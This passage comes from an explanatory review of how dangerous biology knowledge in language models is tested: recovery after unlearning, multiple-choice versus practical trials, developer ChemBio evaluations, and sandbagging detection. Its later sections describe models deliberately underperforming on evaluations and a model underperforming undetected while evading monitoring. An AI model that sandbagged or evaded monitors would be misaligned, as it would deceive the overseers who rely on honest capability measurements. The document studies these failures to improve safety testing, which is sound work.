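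Deeb and Roger checked their method with random birthdays of invented people. A model that had never learned any of them reached at most 31.2% on the tested birthdays after learning the others, so learning some birthdays revealed little about the rest. When they first taught a model all the birthdays and then unlearned them, the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. That is about what you would expect from a model that never knew the birthdays, if the model knew nearly all of them before unlearning. RMU's recovery rate was still high. So the test doesn't always recover unlearned facts, and facts from recent extra training may be easier to remove than facts from a model's original training. This is a reason for caution about benchmarks like TOFU, which teach the model its facts shortly before removing them.

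In another check, researchers made sure the knowledge was still in the model by teaching it birthdays through changes to only the first half of its layers, then unlearning some of them through changes to only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell from 98% to 35%. Reteaching some of these birthdays raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

The test can still miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, reteaching some facts might not help recover the others. The test also only works for facts that are independent of each other, which rules out skills such as programming.

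### Training on something unrelated

The forum study went further by training the six unlearned models on school mathematics problems, with no biology, and then testing them again on WMDP's biology questions. ILU is added to other methods and is meant to make unlearning survive later training.

| Method | WMDP, before | WMDP, after | MMLU, before | MMLU, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
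| RMU with ILU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| Negative preference optimization | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Negative preference optimization with ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| Refusal training | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

All six scores rose, but the researcher counts only five as possible signs of recovery. The exception is the model unlearned with gradient difference, which had also been guessing on MMLU, so the training may have restored its general ability rather than the removed knowledge.

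Training on mathematics problems can't teach a model biology, so this design answers the injection objection more completely than Deeb and Roger's. But the training can restore the model's ability to use the answer options, and models that have never learned the material can score about 40% on WMDP's biology questions by using them. The refusal-trained model's 40.4% is therefore no evidence of recovered knowledge. The 44.3% and 49.3% are hard to interpret, especially since both versions of negative preference optimization wrote incoherent text.

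RMU's 69.5% is well above all of these figures and close to the base model's 73.2%. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model gained only about 2 points from extra training on multiple-choice questions, so better test-taking is unlikely to explain the whole rise. For RMU at least, most of the knowledge the linear probes didn't detect was probably still in the weights.

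## What follows for testing dangerous capabilities?

Models unlearned with RMU scored poorly on biology questions and linear probes, but one of them regained most of its score after training on school mathematics. A developer who ran only the first two tests might have released that model as safe. Developers testing for dangerous capabilities therefore need to know which claims each test can support.

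### Ruling knowledge in, and ruling it out

An evaluator may want to show that a model has some piece of hazardous knowledge, or that it doesn't. If $T$ is the set of all fair tests of that knowledge, the two claims are

$$\text{has it: } \exists\, t \in T \text{ that the model passes} \qquad\qquad \text{lacks it: } \forall\, t \in T,\ \text{the model fails}.$$

Passing one test is enough to show that a model still has the knowledge, provided that a model without it would fail the same test. Showing that the knowledge is gone would require testing every wording, language, format and amount of further training, which nobody can do.

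Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model has the knowledge or lacks it. The test is one that 80% of models with the knowledge would pass, and 5% of models without it. A pass raises the probability that the model has the knowledge to 94%, but a failure only lowers it to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 17\%.$$

Failing three such tests would bring the figure below 1% if the tests' errors were independent. But unlearning can make a model fail several tests for the same reason, for example because it now writes gibberish. If the three tests always gave the same result, the second and third would add no information.

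Developers often avoid having to prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability. In 2025 Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached one of its danger thresholds for biology, so it released the model with stronger safeguards, according to a summary of its *System card* for Claude Opus 4 (2025). But a developer can't treat every model as having reached every threshold. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic did claim that a capability was absent, concluding that the model does not reach the higher threshold, which concerns replacing the world's leading specialists.

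The evidence for Anthropic's judgment came largely from experts who worked with the model and recorded its weaknesses, such as rarely having new ideas and giving over-optimistic plans. This evidence is stronger than a failed quiz because the experts could keep trying. Still, Anthropic found that better prompts and tools reduced some of these weaknesses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the company's similar judgment about the next version but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

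### What the user brings

The right test also depends on who might use the model. Generate-and-recognize theory divides recall into finding candidate answers and checking them, and a person can do one step while the model does the other.

| User | What the user supplies | What the model must add | Closest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A baker with four possible causes in mind | The candidates | The right choice | Multiple choice |
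| A baker who has run out of ideas | The ability to tell a good idea from a bad one | New candidates | Free response, with many samples |
| A beginner with flour and an oven | The goal | Candidates, judgment and help with each step | A practical trial |

An experienced baker who has run out of ideas can ask the model 100 times and keep the one good answer, so the best of the replies matters to them. A beginner can't tell which reply is good, and so depends more on the quality of a typical one.

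Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 fit this division. Users who knew how to challenge the model's advice caught more of its errors, while others tended to carry them forward. When the model went beyond published work, participants needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation. A low free-response score therefore does little to rule out that a model could help a specialist choose from a shortlist. There is also only weak evidence that a beginner could succeed with the model's help if all we have is a high multiple-choice score.

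### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on beginners. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, with goals but no instructions. The tasks included measuring small volumes of liquid and keeping cells alive, and together they represented work that could have both peaceful and harmful uses.

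The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models were the best from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at the time, without safety classifiers. Leading models were already beating experts on several biology benchmarks.

Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial couldn't measure AI's effect precisely. The result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, they had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

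The study found signs of a smaller benefit. In the cell task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it's less reliable than the planned comparison.

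Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate practical help partly because experts write the questions. An expert's question contains the right technical terms and relevant details, whereas a beginner has to work out what to ask and whether to believe the reply. For one task, the models often gave wrong answers about which materials to use, and people with AI were no better at requesting the right ones than people without it. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are better learned by watching someone than by reading.

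Models have improved greatly since then, so the trial is a poor guide to how much help a beginner could get today. For its tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with people skilled in using AI and gave them 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from those of biologists outside the field, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But no group worked without the model for comparison, and the test had trained biologists write plans rather than beginners do laboratory work.

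### What developers test now

Most developers of the strongest models publish their tests for chemical and biological misuse, as *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the format of each test the company uses to judge whether a model could help beginners with known threats. The thresholds come from experts' scores.

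| Test | What the model must do | Threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | Mark all the true statements | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Tacit knowledge | Pick one of four options | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Published protocols | Write a short answer | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unpublished protocols | Write a short answer | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

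OpenAI labels the first two tests multiple-choice, but they differ a lot in how easy their answers are to guess. The virology questions have four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it marks every true one and no false ones. Random marking would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten.

The published-protocol questions were originally multiple-choice. OpenAI rewrote 108 of them to require written answers because that made the test harder and more realistic. This is the only one of the four tests on which Astra stayed below the threshold. Without a multiple-choice score for the same questions, it isn't clear how much of the shortfall comes from the format.

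The result of the tacit-knowledge test depends on how refusals are counted. The two scores imply that Astra got 38 of the 60 questions right and refused or sidestepped 16. The threshold is 48. Astra would have reached about 42 if it had guessed on those 16, and almost 52 if it had done as well on them as on the 44 it answered. OpenAI counts every refusal as a success, which is the cautious choice because, as Ronchetti's results showed, a refusal is no evidence that the model lacks the answer.

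Another solution is to test a *helpful-only* model, a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse. OpenAI reports scores for such a version on tests for its highest threshold, and Anthropic used one for several of its Mythos 5.1 tests after refusals lowered the scores. Anthropic's version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks, though Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions.

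Anthropic combines multiple-choice questions with longer tasks, expert testing and trials with people. It calls its automated tests necessary but not sufficient for judging models as capable as Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment, also highlights how much the judgment depends on tests that need people. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic listed a virology trial and adversarial testing with CAISI, a US government institute.

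A comparison of two other models shows why Anthropic doesn't rely on multiple choice alone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that Opus 5 scored 0.59 on a multiple-choice virology test and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. After Anthropic updated the way it ran the test, the order reversed, with Opus 5 at 0.55 and Mythos 5 at 0.59. Anthropic had meanwhile judged Mythos 5 the stronger model, partly because of a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while Opus 5 didn't deliver the full set in either of its two attempts. Three runs are too few to rank the models reliably, but the project revealed problems that the multiple-choice questions couldn't, such as hours spent on unnecessary checks.

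Developers disclose less about data filtering. OpenAI's description of Astra's training data mentions filtering to reduce personal information, and Anthropic's description for Opus 5 mentions removing duplicates and classifying data. Neither company states there whether it filtered out hazardous biology. Knowing this would help readers interpret a low score, because a model that never learned the material needs different follow-up tests from one that learned to withhold it. Filtering also wouldn't determine how much a model could help someone if it can search the web.

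### Scores far below chance

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on this in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Psychologists have long faced a similar problem with people who fake memory loss, for example to support an insurance claim or avoid responsibility for a crime.

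In the Test of Memory Malingering, a person sees 50 line drawings and then has to pick each one out from a pair. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* explains that someone who remembers nothing should get about half right by guessing. A score well below half suggests that the person recognizes the right drawings and avoids them.

The same calculation works for a model. Suppose it gets 10 of 100 four-option questions right. A model that guessed would average 25, and the probability that it would get 10 or fewer is

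$$P(X \le 10) = \sum_{i=0}^{10} \binom{100}{i}\, 0.25^{\,i}\; 0.75^{\,100-i} \approx 0.00014,$$

or about 1 in 7,300. If the model missed every question it knew and guessed on the others, it must have known about 60 of the answers, since guessing on the other 40 gives 10 right.

A model can score below chance without intending to, through bad luck, a common misconception, or unlearning that trained it towards wrong answers. In the last case, the score is evidence that some trace of the answers remains, but not that the model is trying to deceive anyone.

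The larger weakness is that the test misses anyone who answers at random. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, note that a substantial share of people who feign a problem answer this way. A small amount of hidden knowledge is also hard to detect. A model that knew 20 of the 100 answers, deliberately got those wrong and guessed the rest would average 20 correct, but a model that only guessed would score 20 or lower about 15% of the time.

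In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the method on three small models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects, once normally and once after being told to underperform. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below the 10% expected by chance, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction. Llama did, but by favouring certain letters instead of avoiding right answers, and it chose E or F for 58% of the questions. Its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions where E was correct.

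Cacioli also told the models to pick the least likely answer. Averaged over the four subjects, Qwen scored about 6% and Phi 5%, so both could avoid right answers when told exactly what to do. Llama stayed above chance. The clinical logic therefore holds for some models, but a model told only to do badly may do so in a way the test doesn't detect. These models are very small by current standards, and a stronger one might understand the instruction differently.

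Cacioli suggests looking for unusual patterns in the answer letters a model chooses instead. The first study kept the options in a fixed order, so it couldn't fully separate a preference for a letter from a preference for the answer under it. A follow-up, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), shuffled the options and still found a preference for certain positions. *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation* (2026) draws on personality tests, in which psychologists check whether a person's answers are valid before interpreting the score. But a model that spread its wrong answers evenly across the letters would pass this check too.

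Because psychologists know how real patients perform on memory tests, they have another method that catches people who answer at random. According to *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, real patients with brain disorders do quite well on the Test of Memory Malingering, so a score below 45 out of 50 suggests feigning. This cutoff catches far more people than requiring a score significantly below chance, which would be 18 or lower.

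For a model, the nearest equivalent is a reference model that never learned the material. O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model scored about 35% on WMDP's robust biology questions, so a similar model that scored 25% would be doing worse than the reference. That would be suspicious even though 25% is chance. It wouldn't prove sandbagging, though, because circuit breaking lowered the filtered model's score to 25%.

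Reading a model's written reasoning may not reveal whether it is deliberately underperforming either. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform undetected in tests where researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. This does not show that Astra sandbagged on the biology tests, and OpenAI also reports that it is less likely than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

### Should a cheap test come first?

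Multiple-choice tests are quick, and a program can score them, so a developer can repeat them throughout training. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial spent more than 22,000 hours in the laboratory. If a model has had no knowledge removed and answers the questions willingly, a low score is a fair reason to postpone such a trial, because a model that can't recognize the right answers to basic questions about a task probably can't guide someone through it.

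The savings shrink as models improve, because developers can't use a screen that every new model passes to decide which ones need closer study. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four tests for this reason. Questions that models can answer through shortcuts cause the same problem, since models with less knowledge also score high. The developer then wastes money on further tests, but this is safer than overlooking a dangerous model.

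Low scores are a bigger concern when a developer has used unlearning on a model or trained it to refuse, because another kind of test may still bring out the knowledge. Developers are also most likely to present low scores as a success for these models. Testers should therefore follow a low multiple-choice score on such a model with other kinds of tests.
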